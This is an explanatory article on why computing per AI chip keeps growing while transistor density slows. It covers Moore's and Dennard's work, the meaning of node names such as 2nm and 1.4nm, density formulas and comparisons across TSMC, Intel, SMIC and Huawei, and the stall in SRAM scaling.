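# Slower transistor scaling and the growth of computing per chip

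## What do Moore's law and "computing per chip" measure?

A computer chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that holds transistors, which are electrically controlled switches, and the wiring that connects them. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For about three decades, each generation of transistors also switched faster and used less energy, and people came to use "Moore's law" for both trends. The trend in speed and energy use broke down in the mid-2000s. Growth in transistor counts has slowed since then, but the amount of computing one AI chip can do has kept growing by more than half every year. Both can be true because the number of transistors on a chip and the rate at which it calculates are different quantities.

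### Wafers, dies and packages

A manufacturer prints many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and cuts them apart. Each piece is called a die. The package is the finished unit that a buyer installs. It contains one or more dies, often with their memory, and the connections to the outside. "Chip" can mean a die or a package, but the difference hardly mattered when nearly every package held a single die.

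Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but GPUs also suit AI because they do many identical calculations at once. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) trace how the dies of Nvidia, the dominant GPU maker, grew towards the reticle limit, the largest area that a printing machine can expose at once. In 2024 Nvidia turned to packages in which several dies work as one processor. Figures for computing per chip normally refer to the package, because makers sell whole packages and publish performance ratings for them.

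A die holds logic circuits, which compute; SRAM, which is fast memory for data the logic needs immediately; and analog circuits, which handle continuously varying voltages, for example to send signals off the die. Larger amounts of data are stored outside the compute dies. AI chips usually store them in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM, the ordinary main memory of computers, placed beside the compute dies in the package. Transistor density is measured in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). It differs between logic, SRAM and analog circuits, so a density figure is hard to interpret without knowing which of them it covers.

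### What Moore observed

Moore's law began as a remark about manufacturing cost. Gordon Moore, then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, asked in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) how many components it was economical to put on one circuit. He explained in his *1995 SPIE Speech* that by components he meant transistors, resistors, diodes and capacitors.

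Adding components to a circuit spreads the cost of its silicon and package over more of them, so the cost per component falls almost in proportion. But a more complex circuit is also more likely to contain a defect, and one defect can ruin it. The yield, the share of circuits that work, therefore drops, and past some point the cost per component rises again. The number of components that minimized this cost was about ten in 1962 and about 50 in 1965. Moore saw the number doubling roughly every year and expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970.

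Moore's doubling refers to the component count at the lowest cost per component. The article contains no forecast of computing speed. In a short passage on heat, however, Moore made an observation that later proved very important, that shrinking a circuit lets it run faster "for the same power per unit area".

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth in chip complexity into factors. Complexity had grown about 65,000-fold, or sixteen doublings, from the first planar transistor of 1959 to a memory chip of 1975. Larger dies accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device" advances, as designers wasted less of the surface on isolation and wiring. Even in the law's best years, finer lines contributed less than these advances.

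Moore also thought the gains from cleverness were running out. The 1975 memory chip was packed so tightly that he expected at most another factor of four from this source, so he predicted that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Moore's text gives this packing limit as the reason for the revision, but later accounts differ. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* says he changed the slope because the industry's reference product had shifted from dense memories to less dense processors, and the Computer History Museum's *1965* also mentions the newer processor data.

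The two-year version became the standard one. Intel's *Press Kit* describes it as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost", which keeps the economic half of the idea. The Chip Letter, a newsletter on the history of chips, points out that Moore did not forecast the popular version, in which performance doubles every 18 months.

### Dennard scaling, and why it ended

Speed came in through a different piece of work. At IBM, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltages by the same factor, κ. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) sets out the steps:

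- Each transistor takes up 1/κ² of its former area, so κ² times as many fit on the same silicon.
- Each one switches κ times as fast.
- The energy of one switching event is proportional to capacitance (the charge stored per volt) times voltage squared. Capacitance falls by κ and voltage squared by κ², so the energy falls by κ³.

Power per unit area is the number of transistors times how often they switch times the energy each time:

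κ² × κ × 1/κ³ = 1

In a typical generation, transistor dimensions shrank by a factor κ of about 1.4. The same area then held twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and used the same total power. That gave almost three times the switching per second with no extra heat to remove.

Leakage current limited how far designers could lower a transistor's voltage. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, and to keep its speed at a lower supply voltage, the threshold has to come down as well. But a transistor below its threshold is never fully off, because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross the barrier. This leakage current grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold. It was too small to notice when thresholds were near 800 millivolts, but halving the threshold to 400 multiplies it by something like 10,000. Shrinking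 the transistor doesn't solve the problem, because the energy of the electrons depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size. By the 90 nm node (a generation of manufacturing process), leakage was adding noticeably to the power of whole chips, and designers could no longer lower the threshold at the old pace.

Horowitz, Alon and colleagues found in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) that supply voltage had barely fallen since the 130 nm node. They also showed that designers had been doubling clock rates with each generation, well beyond the factor of 1.4 that shrinking provided, and that power per unit area had risen about thirtyfold since the mid-1980s. The fastest processors were by then close to 130 watts, which the National Research Council gives as the limit for air cooling, so power could rise little further.

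With voltage fixed, energy per switch falls only by a factor of κ, so a full die of smaller, faster transistors draws κ² times the power, or about double. To stay within the old power limit, a designer can fill half the area and run it 1.4 times as fast. The shrink then increases computing per chip by a factor of 1.4, compared with almost three when voltage also fell.

Sources date the end of Dennard scaling to 2005 or 2006, though the voltage figures suggest it happened over several years. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) puts the practical ceiling on clock rates at around 4 GHz, or four billion cycles a second, and connects it with Intel's decision in 2004 to cancel two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk. Transistor counts kept rising, and manufacturers used the new transistors to add processor cores. Ghose (2024), in *General-Purpose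 Multicore Architectures*, gives two reasons: simpler cores produce less heat per unit area, and making a single core more elaborate had begun to require a lot of hardware for little added speed. In a National Research Council comparison, Intel's Pentium 4 would run about six times as fast as its older i486 if both were built in the same technology, but it would draw 23 times the power. Several modest cores do better if the work can be divided among them, and the matrix arithmetic of AI divides very well.

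The Stanford computer architect Hennessy (2019) broke down forty years of processor gains, roughly a millionfold in all. Wider data paths brought a factor of 4, overlapping instructions 10 to 20, and multiple cores 32. By far the largest gain came from clock speed, which rose from 3 MHz to 4 GHz, a factor of about 1,300, but has since stopped rising.

### An identity for computing per chip

The usual measure of an AI chip's output is floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s, where an operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A FLOP/s figure should be given with its number format, which specifies how many bits encode each number (16 for FP16, 4 for FP4). Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs smaller circuits, and on Nvidia's chips halving the bits usually doubles the rate, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. The rate also depends on tensor cores,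 circuits that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, while Nvidia's first tensor core, in 2017, did 64 of each.

The National Research Council describes the raw speed of a single processor as clock rate times instructions per cycle. Extending that product to a whole package, and counting operations in place of instructions, gives:

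**operations per second per package = transistor density × silicon area × operations per transistor per cycle × clock rate**

Density times area is the number of transistors. Multiplying that by the third factor, operations per transistor per cycle, gives operations per cycle, and multiplying by the clock rate gives operations per second. The density here is the average over the finished compute dies, including SRAM and analog circuits, and the area excludes the HBM.

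The equation is true by definition, so it doesn't explain why its third factor changes. That factor is operations per cycle divided by the number of transistors, so it reflects everything designers do with a given set of transistors. It rises when they add tensor cores, shorten the number format or give more of the die to arithmetic, and it falls when they add cache.

Round numbers show how output can triple while density rises by 20%. Both packages here are invented:

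| | Older package | Newer package | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density, finished die | 100 MTr/mm² | 120 MTr/mm² | 1.2 |
| Silicon area | 800 mm² | 1,600 mm² | 2 |
| Operations per cycle, per million transistors | 10 | 12.5 | 1.25 |
| Clock rate | 1.25 GHz | 1.25 GHz | 1 |
| Output, FP16 | 1,000 trillion FLOP/s | 3,000 trillion FLOP/s | 3 |

The newer package has two dies instead of one, and its designers get a quarter more work from each transistor. These two changes would have raised output 2.5-fold even without any gain in density. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add, density accounts for about a sixth of the growth.

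### Per package, per area, per watt or per dollar

Output per package tripled in this example, but output per square millimetre rose by only half, because the area doubled. If power also went from 500 to 900 watts and the price from $20,000 to $50,000, output per watt would be up by two thirds and output per dollar by a fifth. Neither an operator with a fixed electricity supply, who cares about output per watt, nor a laboratory with a fixed budget, which cares about output per dollar, would get three times the output.

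Computing per chip has grown faster than computing per dollar or per watt, and the gaps compound each year. Across Nvidia's data-center GPUs from 2007 to 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that peak FP16 output per GPU grew 62.3% a year, doubling in about 1.4 years, while output per dollar of release price grew 40.8% a year, doubling in about 2.0 years. For the fastest model of each year, the rates were 68.7% per GPU and 55.4% per watt. The per-dollar rate also depends on how chips are weighted. Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* estimates growth of about 49% a year for 2023 to 2025, counting each chip by how much buyers spent on it and correcting for inflation.

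Estimates of the growth in computing per chip vary with how operations are counted. The Chip Letter quotes a figure from Epoch AI, a research group, of 32% a year for 16-bit arithmetic on AI hardware, about half the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues report. Much of the difference comes from how tensor cores are treated. Del Sozzo and colleagues count them as a continuation of ordinary FP16 arithmetic, and they criticise earlier studies for tracking the two separately, which leaves the jump from one to the other out of the trend. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, gives nearly double their rate, but it counts operations as equivalent even as their precision falls from FP16 to FP4. All these figures are for peak performance, which assumes that data always reaches the arithmetic circuits in time, and memory bandwidth grew by only 22.6% a year over the same period.

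## What do names such as 2nm and 1.4nm mean?

Node names seem to measure transistor density, one of the four factors behind computing per package. TSMC, the world's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), started volume production of its 2nm process in late 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*, and plans a 1.4nm process for 2028. No dimension that a chipmaker prints on a 2nm chip is anywhere near 2 nm. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) explains the number as "the size of transistors on a chip", which was roughly right until the 1990s.

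### How the names parted from the dimensions

The number in a node's name once referred to two dimensions that were about equal, the gate length and the half-pitch. The gate length is the distance between the two ends of a transistor, and a shorter gate made the transistor switch faster. The half-pitch is half the distance from the start of one metal wire to the start of the next. According to *The Node Is Nonsense*, the two stayed close through the 1970s and 1980s. Each generation shrank both by about 30%, which doubled the density of transistors. The number in the name also fell by about 30% each time, from 90 to 65, 45 and 32 nm.

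In the mid-1990s makers began to shorten gates faster than they reduced the spacing of the wiring. Intel says node names stopped matching gate length in 1997. At the 130 nm node, gates were only 70 nm long. Later the gates almost stopped shrinking, but the names kept falling by the usual factor and became smaller than the gate lengths. In 2011 Intel's 22 nm node introduced the FinFET, a transistor whose channel is a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides. That node had 26 nm gates, a half-pitch of 40 nm and fins 8 nm wide, so none of its main dimensions matched the name. At the 7 nm node, gates were 15 nm long, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology*.

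A silicon gate can't get much shorter than that, because a very short gate no longer shuts off the current. SemiWiki's *Standard Cell Scaling* puts the minimum at about 16 nm for a FinFET and 13 nm for a nanosheet transistor, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all four sides. The 2nm processes of TSMC, Samsung and Intel all use nanosheets. Neighbouring gates also must be much further apart than their own length, because an electrical contact and two insulating spacers have to fit between them.

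Once the number no longer referred to a physical dimension, chipmakers could choose it freely. In 2017 Mark Bohr, then Intel's director of process architecture, complained in *Let's clear up the node naming mess* that some companies had moved to a new name with little or no gain in density. Four years later Intel renamed its own future processes. According to AnandTech, the process planned as 5nm became 20A, and 7nm+ became Intel 3. The A stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre, but PC Gamer's *Nanometer no more* reported that Intel called it purely a name.

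The engineers' association IEEE applied the old definition, half the tightest wire pitch, to newer chips in its *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020). Chips about to go on sale as 5nm that year had a tightest pitch of 36 nm, so IEEE classed them as 18 nm. By the same rule, Intel's current 18A process, with a tightest pitch of 32 nm, is a 16 nm process.

### From pitches to density

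Designers assemble logic from standard cells, ready-made blocks of equal height that sit side by side in rows. Three dimensions describe them:

- The contacted gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next, with room for a contact between them. It sets the width of a cell.
- The cell height is the pitch of the wires that run across the cell, usually those of the second metal layer, multiplied by the number of wires that fit.
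- The minimum metal pitch is the tightest wire spacing anywhere on the chip, usually in the lowest layer.

For 18A, Intel gives a gate pitch of 50 nm and two cell heights, 180 nm for fast cells and 160 nm for dense ones. TSMC's main technical paper on N2, its 2nm process, gave no pitches (Jones 2025, *IEDM 2025*), so outsiders have to estimate them. Forecasts are a poor substitute for published figures. IEEE's 2021 roadmap, as quoted in the encyclopedia article *2 nm process*, projected a gate pitch of 45 nm and a metal pitch of 20 nm for a "2.1 nm" node, much tighter than 18A turned out to be.

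Some cells pack transistors more tightly than others, so a density figure requires an agreed mix. Bohr proposed to revive an older formula with two cells. One is a two-input NAND gate, among the simplest logic circuits, with four transistors. The other is a scan flip-flop, a much larger cell that stores one bit and has extra circuitry for testing. The weights reflect the share of small and large cells in typical designs:

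**logic density = 0.6 × (NAND transistors ÷ NAND area) + 0.4 × (flip-flop transistors ÷ flip-flop area)**

TSMC's N6, an improved version of its 7nm process, makes a good worked example, because the teardown laboratory of the research firm SemiAnalysis has measured it. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, found a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 240 nm. A NAND cell has two working gates and one dummy gate that isolates it from its neighbour, so it is three gate pitches wide. Its area is 3 × 57 × 240 = 41,040 nm², and four transistors on that area come to 97.5 MTr/mm². The layout of the flip-flop is harder to find, but the published densities imply about 1.68 transistors for each gate pitch of its width, or 123.1 MTr/mm². The weighted sum is:

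0.6 × 97.5 + 0.4 × 123.1 = 107.7 MTr/mm²

For cells with a single dummy gate, the formula therefore reduces to about 1.474 divided by the product of gate pitch and cell height, both in micrometres. It also works for a different manufacturer's process, Intel's old 10nm, which had a gate pitch of 54 nm and a cell height of 272 nm. The formula gives 100.3 MTr/mm², while WikiChip calculates 100.76 and Intel reported 100.8. For 18A, it gives 164 MTr/mm² for the fast cells and 184 for the dense ones.

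The shortcut leaves out metal pitch, which matters only as far as it limits cell height, and designers have other ways to shrink a cell. Intel improved area by about 20% with no change in gate pitch when it went from two dummy gates between cells to one, according to SemiWiki. Intel 4's tighter pitches alone would have raised density over Intel 7 by a factor of only 1.22, according to WikiChip Fuse's *A Look At Intel 4 Process Technology*, but Intel puts the full gain for fast logic at about a factor of two.

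Density rose from Intel 3 to 18A even though the gate pitch stayed at 50 nm and the tightest metal pitch widened from 30 to 32 nm, as a table in Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* shows. The dense cells shrank from 210 to 160 nm in height, which by the formula raises density 1.31-fold. Intel gives 1.3. Backside power delivery explains a large part of this. 18A feeds current to the transistors from the back of the wafer, which frees the wiring on the front for signals.

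Bohr's formula leaves out SRAM, analog circuits and the gaps that designers leave around hot spots. SRAM cells are so regular that TSMC fitted 286 MTr/mm² into a test array on its 5nm process, so a chip with larger caches can have more transistors per area on the same process. Analysts also use different methods. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* quotes the analysis firm TechInsights, which estimated 313 MTr/mm² for the dense cells of N2, 238 for those of 18A and 231 for Samsung's SF2. Bohr's formula gives 184 for the same 18A cells. Density figures are therefore comparable only when they come from the same list.

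### Tighter wires, lower density

SMIC, China's largest foundry, is the clearest example of how a single pitch can mislead. Export controls keep it from buying EUV machines, which print with light of 13.5 nm wavelength, so it uses older machines with longer wavelengths and builds up the finest patterns in several steps. The SemiAnalysis laboratory cut open a Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's newest process, N+3, and found a minimum metal pitch of 32.5 nm. That is smaller than the 36 nm pitch in Intel's Panther Lake processors, which are made on 18A.

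| Process | Minimum metal pitch | Gate pitch | Cell height | Logic-cell density (Bohr) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6, dense cells | about 40 nm | 57 nm | 240 nm | 107.7 MTr/mm² |
| SMIC N+3 | 32.5 nm | 57 nm | 228 nm | 113.4 MTr/mm² |
| Intel 18A, fast cells | 36 nm as shipped | 50 nm | 180 nm | 164 MTr/mm² |
| Intel 18A, dense cells | 32 nm supported | 50 nm | 160 nm | 184 MTr/mm² |

The wires in SMIC's N+3 process are about 10% closer together than those in Panther Lake, which is made on Intel's 18A process, yet 18A's fast cells hold 44% more transistors in the same area. N+3 has to fit wide power wires along the top and bottom of every cell, while 18A moves them to the back of the chip. Compared with TSMC's N6, N+3 has its lowest wires 19% closer together but is only 5% denser. N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, and the pitch of the second metal layer, which helps to set the cell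 height, is about 40 nm in both.

The name of SMIC's N+3 process doesn't include a length, and before the teardowns observers guessed that it was a 5nm, 6nm or improved 7nm process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that it was significantly less scaled than TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes, which is consistent with SemiAnalysis's comparison to N6.

### Full steps and variants

A full step brings new design rules (the minimum widths and spacings allowed in a layout), and customers have to redo their designs to use it. A variant keeps all or most of the design rules of the process it is based on and improves speed, power or density by a few percent. The size of the number doesn't show whether a process is a full step or a variant. TSMC's N6 is a variant of N7 and its N4 is a variant of N5, but N2 is a full step from N3.

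The current and planned names are listed below. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) is the source for most of TSMC's dates and the one for Intel's 14A.

| Name | What it is | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N3 | Full step; variants include N3P and N3X | 2022 |
| TSMC N2 | Full step, TSMC's first with nanosheets | Late 2025 |
| TSMC N2P, N2X, N2U | Variants of N2 | 2026 to 2028 |
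| TSMC A16 | N2P with backside power | 2027 |
| TSMC A14 | Full step | 2028 |
| TSMC A13 | A14 shrunk by 3% in each direction | 2029 |
| TSMC A12 | Successor to A16, built on A14, with backside power | 2029 |
| Intel 18A | Full step | 2025 |
| Intel 18A-P | Variant of 18A | Trial ("risk") production in June 2026 |
| Intel 14A | Next full step | 2027–28 |
| Samsung SF2 | Samsung's 2nm process; SF2P is a variant | In products by 2026 |
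| Samsung SF1.4 | Next full step | First planned for 2027, later postponed |

A16 uses the same transistors as N2P, so it is not a new generation between N2 and A14, though its name may suggest one. TSMC made it for data-centre chips, which draw so much current that power delivery becomes a problem. A12 will replace A16 in 2029. Tom's Hardware expects A12 to improve on A16 by about as much as A14 improves on N2, which would make it a full generation for data-centre chips. Phone chips are to move from N2 to A14 and A13, without backside power.

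Going from 2nm to 1.4nm multiplies the number in the name by 0.7, which used to mean that density doubled. But TSMC promises that A14, its 1.4nm process, will have only a little over 20% more logic density than its 2nm process. Samsung's names track density even less closely. In the TechInsights list, its 2nm process, SF2, has the same density as SF3P, which is named as a 3nm process.

### What "1.4nm-equivalent" claims

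Huawei (2026) announced in May that by 2031 its high-end chips would have "a transistor density that is equivalent to 14 Å (1.4 nm) processes". Fortune took this to mean that Huawei might make 1.4nm semiconductors. But Huawei's claim is about density, which it plans to reach mainly by stacking layers of logic. It divides the number of transistors in all layers by the area of the package footprint, whereas foundries give the density of a single layer.

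According to SemiAnalysis's reading of the roadmap, Huawei is aiming for 295 MTr/mm² in 2031. TSMC hasn't published a density for A14, but multiplying 18A's 184 MTr/mm² by TechInsights' ratio of N2 to 18A (313 to 238), and then by the 1.23-fold gain in logic density that Tom's Hardware lists for A14, gives a rough estimate of 298. Huawei's target therefore matches a 1.4nm process if the density of its stacked layers is added together and TSMC's is not. The comparison changes greatly if both companies' layers are added together. STEEL Team and colleagues calculate 460 MTr/mm² for AMD's MI450X, a 2026 AI chip that stacks TSMC's N2 dies on N3P dies.

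Huawei's density figures for its next phone chip also depend on how it counts transistors. It claims that stacking will raise density from 155 to 238 MTr/mm². Caixin's *Huawei’s Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026) quotes a consultant, Wu Zihao, who says that Huawei uses a higher coefficient than the industry formula, which inflates the result by 35.7%, and that the industry formula would give 175 instead of 238. Using a coefficient of 2 instead of 1.474 would produce exactly this gap. A coefficient of 2 counts a pair of transistors at every gate pitch, as if cells needed no dummy gates. Applied to N+3's pitches, it gives 154 MTr/mm², almost the same as Huawei's starting figure of 155.

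Density is also only one property of a process. Another analyst in Caixin's article, Zhang Binlei, called the design an engineering breakthrough but warned that it can't remove the performance gap between manufacturing generations. Adding a second layer above a layer of N+3 transistors doesn't make them switch faster or use less energy.

### Attempts to replace the names

Bohr wanted every chipmaker to publish its transistor density, calculated with his formula, along with its SRAM cell size. In *Foundries Need Clear Benchmarks*, Merritt (2017) wrote that rival foundries answered with "a deafening silence". Merritt called the metric somewhat self-serving and suspected that Intel was ahead on density at the time. SemiWiki's *Leading Edge Logic Comparison* (2018) still gave each process a value in nanometres, but calculated it from density so that all makers could be compared on one scale.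 It showed Intel slightly ahead in 2017 and forecast that TSMC would pass it in 2018.

Two more proposals date from around 2020. Paolo Gargini, who chairs IEEE's roadmap, suggested stating the gate pitch, the metal pitch and the number of transistor tiers, so that 5nm would become G48M36T1. This label would show whether transistors are stacked, but it omits cell height, which strongly affects density. Gate pitch times metal pitch is 1,853 nm² for SMIC's N+3 and 1,800 nm² for 18A as shipped. These figures differ by only 3%, while the densities of the two processes differ by 44%.

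A group of academics, several with ties to TSMC or Intel, preferred a measure made up of three densities: those of logic, main memory, and the connections between the two. They wanted a measure that rises with progress and has no natural end, partly because they feared that names counting down towards zero were driving students away from the field. They left open how to measure logic density, which is the hardest part to agree on.

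Intel's Michael Mayberry objected, telling Samuel Moore that no single number can capture how good a node is, though he thought an imperfect standard would be better than the current branding. Micron's Gurtej Singh Sandhu also objected, saying that memory buyers care most about cost per bit. The chip designer Arm had given up on a single figure and instead measured whole blocks of real processors, because processors differ so much in their mix of logic and SRAM.

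The foundries have kept their names, which customers can still use to identify the design rules and the rough order of generations within one maker's range. A company with a chip on N2P can reuse its circuits on N2U, but it needs new tools and layouts for A14. Similarly, a customer could move an N7 design to N6 unchanged. The die stayed the same size, and a higher share of dies worked because N6 needs fewer printing steps.

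## Has transistor density stalled, or only slowed?

Transistor density is still rising, but much more slowly than it used to. By TSMC's figures, a typical chip made in 2028 will have about 1.8 times as many transistors per square millimetre as one made in 2020. If density had doubled every two years, it would have 16 times as many. SRAM did stall, with cells no smaller in TSMC's 2nm process of 2025 than in its 5nm process of 2020.

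### TSMC's gains, process by process

TSMC reports a density gain for most new processes, always relative to one of its older processes. The logic gains below are for standard cells, and the mixed-chip gains are for a die that also contains SRAM and analog circuits.

| Process | Volume production | Compared with | Logic gain | Mixed-chip gain | SRAM cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 2018 | – | – | – | 0.027 µm² |
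| N5 | 2020 | N7 | 1.84× | 1.5–1.7× (phone chip) | 0.021 µm² |
| N3 | Late 2022 | N5 | 1.6× | – | 0.0199 µm² |
| N3E | 2023 | N5 | 1.39–1.56× | 1.3× | 0.021 µm² |
| N2 | Late 2025 | N3E | about 1.2× (estimate) | 1.15× | 0.021 µm² |
| A16 | 2027 | N2P | – | 1.07–1.10× | – |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | 1.23× | 1.2× | under 0.017 µm² |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | 1.06× | 1.06× | – |

The N5 logic gain comes from the research abstract in TSMC's *Logic*. The mixed-chip range for N5 is based on a projection in WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* that a typical phone chip would shrink by 35 to 40%. N3E has two logic gains because TSMC offers several kinds of cell. According to Jones's *IEDM 2022* (2023), cells with the same number of fins as on N5 are 1.39 times as dense, while cells that alternate between two fins and one are 1.56 times as dense. TSMC's abstract for N2 gives only a chip gain, of more than 1.15×,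 so the logic gain in that row is estimated from it.

The newest figures are for A14, and TSMC announced them in April 2025. 권 (2026) reports in *TSMC, 1.4나노 개발 공개·삼성은 2나노 고도화⋯AI칩 수주 경쟁* that TSMC will present the details on 14 December 2026 at IEDM, the main conference on transistor technology. The presentation's abstract repeats the 20% gain in chip density and adds the SRAM cell size.

The density gain also depends on which node is used for comparison. N2's 1.15× gain is relative to N3E, but many customers will come from N3P, a later variant. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* lists N3P as 1.04 times as dense as N3E, so their gain would be only about 1.11×.

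### Why a mixed chip gains less than its logic

TSMC's mixed chip is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog. Its density figure is a better guide to a finished product than the figure for logic alone, because the three kinds of circuit shrink at different rates.

Take a 100 mm² die on N3E with this mix. On N5, its 50 mm² of logic would have needed 78 mm², at a gain of 1.56×. Its 30 mm² of SRAM would have needed the same 30 mm², because the cells are the same size. For analog circuits, TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC* gives a gain of at most 1.1× from N5 to the original N3, so the remaining 20 mm² would have needed 22 mm². The N5 die would measure 130 mm² in all:

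0.5 × 1.56 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 1.30

This matches the 1.3× in the table. If the 50/30/20 shares describe the older die instead of the newer one, the same inputs give 1.25×. The result also depends heavily on how much cache a chip has. With 30% logic, 60% SRAM and 10% analog, the gain from N5 to N3E would be only 1.18×.

The same calculation gives the missing logic gain for N2. SRAM arrays became 1.1 times as dense and the whole chip 1.15 times, so logic must have become 1.20 times as dense if analog circuits shrank by a tenth, or 1.24 times if they didn't shrink at all.

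### From gains to doubling times

If density grows by a factor G over t years, its doubling time is t × ln 2 ÷ ln G. From N5 in 2020 to A14 in 2028, the mixed-chip gains multiply to:

1.3 × 1.15 × 1.2 = 1.79

Over eight years, that is a doubling time of 9.5 years. A13 will bring the total to 1.9× in 2029, so a typical chip's density will still not have doubled after nine years. A16, which TSMC designed for data-centre chips, will reach about 1.6× N5's density in 2027, a doubling time of about ten years.

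Logic density has improved more. With the denser N3E cells, the gains from N5 to A14 multiply to 2.3×, or a doubling every 6.6 years. With the 1.39× cells, the total is 2.05×, or a doubling every 7.7 years.

| Measure | Period | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classic rate | Any eight years | 16× | 2 years |
| TSMC logic cells, N7 to N5, as announced | 2018–2020 | 1.84× | 2.3 years |
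| TSMC logic cells, N5 to A14 | 2020–2028 | 2.05–2.3× | 6.6–7.7 years |
| TSMC mixed chip, N5 to A14 | 2020–2028 | 1.79× | 9.5 years |
| TSMC mixed chip, N5 to A16 | 2020–2027 | 1.6× | about 10 years |
| TSMC SRAM cell, N5 to A14 | 2020–2028 | 1.24× | 26 years |

Absolute densities lead to a similar conclusion. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, put N5's gate pitch at 51 nm and the height of its dense cells at 210 nm. With these dimensions, Bohr's formula gives 138 MTr/mm² for logic cells. Multiplying by 2.3 gives 317 MTr/mm² for A14, fairly close to the 298 MTr/mm² estimated from Intel's 18A.

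Density growth slowed after N5, and there is little sign that it has slowed further since. The projection for phone chips implies growth of 24 to 29% a year from N7 to N5. Mixed-chip density grew about 8% a year from N5 to N3E and 7% a year from N3E to N2, and it should grow 6 to 8% a year from N2 to A14, depending on when in 2028 production starts. Part of the slowdown comes from a longer gap between processes. Gwennap, in *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait*, noted that 3nm chips would ship three years after 5nm ones, although TSMC aims for a new process every two years.

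### Promised and delivered gains

Several of these figures are promises, and TSMC has missed some of its promises before. It announced a 1.84× gain in logic density for N5, but Patel and Ahmad, citing the newsletter Angstronomics, put the real gain at about 1.52×. They accuse TSMC of lying, which may be too harsh, because foundries choose which circuits to measure, and a well-chosen block can shrink by more than the standard cells in Bohr's formula. The difference was still large for customers. At 1.52×, logic density was doubling every 3.3 years even between N7 and N5.

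TSMC first promised that N3 would have 1.7 times the logic density of N5 and 1.2 times the SRAM density. It later cut the logic figure to 1.6 times, and the SRAM cell shrank by only 5%. N3 was also hard to manufacture at a good yield, so TSMC partly redesigned it as N3E, which has wider spacings and gives up the small SRAM gain. Patel and Ahmad expected the move to N3E to make most chips about 30% denser, although the best logic cells offered a 56% gain.

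A14 could fall short too. TSMC announced an 84% gain in logic density for N5, but N5 delivered 52%, or about 62% of the promised gain. If A14 delivered the same share, a mixed chip would gain 12% instead of 20%, and the doubling time from N5 would rise from 9.5 to 10.7 years. Early signs are good, however. *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (Shilov, 2026) reported that A14 was progressing faster than N2 had at the same stage. According to *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (IT之家, 2026), A14's yield is in line with TSMC's expectations.

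### SRAM: a stall, and perhaps an end to it

An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Chips contain millions of identical copies, so the cell's area is among the clearest measures of how far a process has shrunk. TSMC's densest cell shrank from 0.027 µm² on N7 to 0.021 µm² on N5, a 1.29× gain in density. N3's cell was slightly smaller, but few chips other than Apple's used it, and both N3E and N2 went back to 0.021 µm². One reason, according to Gwennap, is that TSMC increasingly relies on design changes to shrink its logic cells, and these changes don't shrink SRAM cells.

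Reports about SRAM on N2 seemed to contradict each other. TSMC announced a record SRAM density of about 38 megabits per square millimetre (Mb/mm²), and *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reported that the cell had shrunk to 0.0175 µm². But the abstract in TSMC's *Memory* gives a cell of 0.021 µm², the same as on N5, and a density 1.1 times that of the previous process.

Both of TSMC's figures can be right because they measure different things. A block of SRAM, called a macro, consists of the cells plus the circuits that select, read and write them. Jones calculated how much of a macro the cells fill. On N7 the density was 25.0 Mb/mm² and the cell area 0.027 µm², so the cells filled 25.0 × 0.027 = 0.675 of each square millimetre, and the other third was overhead. For N2 the same calculation gives 38.1 × 0.021 = 0.80. TSMC fitted more memory into the same area by shrinking the overhead around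 the cells.

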